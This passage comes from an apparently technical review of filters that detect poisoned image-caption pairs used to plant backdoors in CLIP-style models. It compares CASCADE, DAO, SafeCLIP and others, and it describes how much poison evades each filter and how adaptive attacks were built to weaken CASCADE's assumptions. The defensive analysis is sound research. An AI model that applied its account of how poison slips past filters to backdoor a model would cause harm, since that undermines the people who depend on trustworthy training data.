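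These results are much better than RoCLIP's or SafeCLIP's in the same experiments, including on the targeted attack, though the result for that attack again comes from only one image. Discarding 1% of the data was enough for the patch. The claim that 5% is enough for the other triggers is overstated, since two backdoors still worked 9.6% and 15.0% of the time after the filter discarded 10%.

The unimodal loss mattered for those two. With three triggers, discarding 10% of the data should catch at least 95% of the poison, leaving at most 115 of about 2,300 poisoned pairs. Those seem to be enough to create a weak backdoor under ordinary training, but not when the unimodal loss is added. In the label-consistent attack, the filter probably missed more than 80 of about 1,600 poisoned pairs, yet attack success was 0.0% even without the unimodal loss. This fits the earlier suggestion that models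 learn a trigger more slowly when the captions are correct.

Scoring CC3M takes about 15 minutes on four A100 graphics processors, and ranking by ABL's signal takes 4.1 hours. The 15 minutes exclude training the first model, which takes about 100 GPU hours and which the defender then throws away. The full procedure therefore uses roughly twice as much compute as ordinary training. SafeCLIP adds about 30%, according to its own paper.

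### A detector with a statistical guarantee

In August 2026, Chen and colleagues proposed CASCADE, a two-stage filter that uses a public CLIP model and part of a captioning model instead of first training a model on the suspect data. The second stage uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns any measure of oddness into a test with a known error rate.

The first stage looks for captions that don't fit their images. The captioning model turns the image's vector into the text vector it would expect, $\hat t$. With $\kappa$ for cosine similarity, $x$ for the image vector and $t$ for the vector of the actual caption, the score is

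$$
\Delta = \lvert \kappa(x,\hat t) - \kappa(x,t) \rvert
$$

A small $\Delta$ means the caption fits about as well as a generated one would. CASCADE fits three bell curves to the scores and accepts a pair as clean if its probability of belonging to the curve centred on the lowest scores is above 0.8. It takes the 100 pairs with the largest $\Delta$ as a reference set of probable poison. The remaining pairs go on to the second stage.

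The second stage relies on poisoned captions resembling one another, since they all name the same class. For each remaining caption, it computes $\alpha$, which is 1 minus the average similarity to the reference captions. It computes an $\alpha_i$ for each reference caption in the same way, against the other 99. With $q=100$ references, the p-value is

$$
p = \frac{1+\#\{i : \alpha_i \ge \alpha\}}{q+1}
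$$

A pair counts as clean if $p \le \varepsilon$. Take $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and these invented values:

| Caption | $\alpha$ | References with an equal or higher $\alpha_i$ | $p$ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a photo of a ripe banana" (poisoned) | 0.10 | 60 | 0.60 | discard |
| "banana bread cooling on a rack" (clean) | 0.19 | 7 | 0.08 | discard |
| "a girl eats a banana on a bench" (poisoned) | 0.27 | 2 | 0.03 | keep |
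| "the day we moved in" (clean) | 0.70 | 0 | 0.01 | keep |

The porch photograph, which SafeCLIP might never have trusted, passes the filter because its caption has nothing to do with bananas, while the banana bread is filtered out. The girl on the bench is an example of the error that the guarantee is meant to limit, in which a poisoned caption is counted as clean. If a poisoned caption and the 100 references all come from the same distribution, the caption is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the ranking, so the probability that it takes one of the five that count as clean is 5/101, just under 5%.

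That condition doesn't strictly hold. The references are the most extreme mismatches in the dataset rather than a random sample of the poison, and 2% to 8% of them were clean in the tests. Chen and colleagues call the assumption idealised and show that detection still works with considerable contamination. The guarantee also doesn't cover pairs that the first stage accepts, because the second stage never examines them.

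An attack can also succeed even when the share of missed poison is limited. At the 0.5% poisoning rate they used, CC3M would contain about 16,500 poisoned pairs, and missing 5% of them would leave more than 800. Bansal and colleagues needed 75 to create a backdoor. The defender can't fix this by choosing a much smaller $\varepsilon$. With 100 references, the lowest possible p-value is 1/101, so the second stage would discard everything it examines if $\varepsilon$ were below about 1%. At 1%, about 160 poisoned pairs could still get through.

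### What CASCADE achieved

The measured results are better than the guarantee. Averaged over nine backdoor attacks, CASCADE would have to discard 5.79% of the clean pairs to catch all the poison, and DAO 7.85%. Fine-tuning on the pairs CASCADE kept reduced average attack success from 80.37% to 0.12%. Clean accuracy was 58.17%, compared with 59.69% for training on clean data. The corresponding figures for DAO were 3.71% attack success and 56.07% clean accuracy. Detection took 12 minutes.

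Chen and colleagues also designed attacks to weaken CASCADE's assumptions that poisoned captions fit their images badly and resemble one another. The strongest attack raised the share of clean pairs that CASCADE has to discard to 11.38%. These attacks succeeded 78.69% to 90.26% of the time without a defence and 8.49% to 11.03% of the time after filtering. CASCADE is therefore still vulnerable, but much less so than UBT and RoCLIP were to attacks designed against them.

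Some of the comparison figures are unreliable. The shares of clean pairs that must be discarded when using ABL's and SafeCLIP's signals against BadNet, Blended and WaNet are identical to those Huang and colleagues published. But the earlier figures were for catching 95% of the poisoned pairs at poisoning rates of 0.1% or less, while the new ones are supposed to be for catching all of them at 0.5%. DAO's two figures for BadNet also contradict each other. If discarding 2.06% of the clean pairs catches every poisoned pair, then each poisoned pair ranks above at least 97.94% of the clean ones, so the AUC must be at least 97.94%, but the reported AUC is 95.27%. CASCADE's lead over DAO is small enough that such errors could account for it.

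The CASCADE paper also leaves one of its own results unexplained. Fine-tuning on only the pairs accepted by the first stage gave an attack success rate of 89.27% for BadCLIP, an earlier attack, so those pairs must have included poison. In the published algorithm, the second stage only adds pairs to this set, yet the full method had an attack success rate of 0.26%. The extra clean data may have diluted the poison.

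All nine attacks use triggers and many poisoned pairs. In a targeted attack with only a few false captions, at least 90 of the 100 references would be clean, and the second stage would mostly search for captions that resemble the clean references.

### Missed poison and discarded clean data

The share of clean pairs lost at full detection is useful for comparing filters, but in practice a defender who doesn't know which pairs are poisoned can't choose the threshold that catches them all. At its working threshold, CASCADE caught 98.27% of the WaNet pairs, which would leave about 285 of 16,500. The attack then failed completely in a gently fine-tuned model, but that doesn't establish whether it would also fail in a model trained from scratch for 30 epochs on data that includes those pairs.

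*BadCLIP++* tested three filters on its 500,000 pairs. Against BadNet, two of them flagged many clean pairs and still missed some of the poison. VDC, which uses a vision-language model to check through questions whether each caption fits its image, caught 89.23% of the poison and wrongly flagged 28.85% of the clean pairs. That leaves about 160 poisoned pairs and discards some 144,000 clean ones. PSBD, which looks at how a model's predictions change under random disturbance, flags half of the data by design. It caught 94.20% of the poison, leaving 87 poisoned pairs, which is more than Bansal and colleagues needed for a successful attack.

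DAO caught 78.32% in the same test, far less than in the experiments by Huang and colleagues. The settings were very different, however. This test used 64 neighbours in batches of 128, and half a batch is hardly a local neighbourhood, so the result isn't strong evidence against DAO. Against the paper's own attack, DAO caught 68.38%, VDC 58.21% and PSBD 0.30%.

Discarding clean data has so far reduced accuracy only slightly. When Huang and colleagues discarded 10% of their dataset, about 230,000 pairs, at least 99% of those pairs were clean, but accuracy on ImageNet fell by only about a quarter of a percentage point on average. Part of the reason is that CC3M contains many useless pairs, such as placeholder images reading "this image is no longer available" that still have their old captions. The loss was larger in a test with three triggers and one target, where average linear-probe accuracy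 over seven datasets fell from 57.3% to 54.2%.

Missing poison does more harm than discarding clean pairs, at least until a filter starts to remove subjects that are merely rare. This favours discarding generously, though a defender could still use the discarded pairs. Huang and colleagues suggest treating them as the risky set in staged training like SafeCLIP's, but report no experiment that does this.
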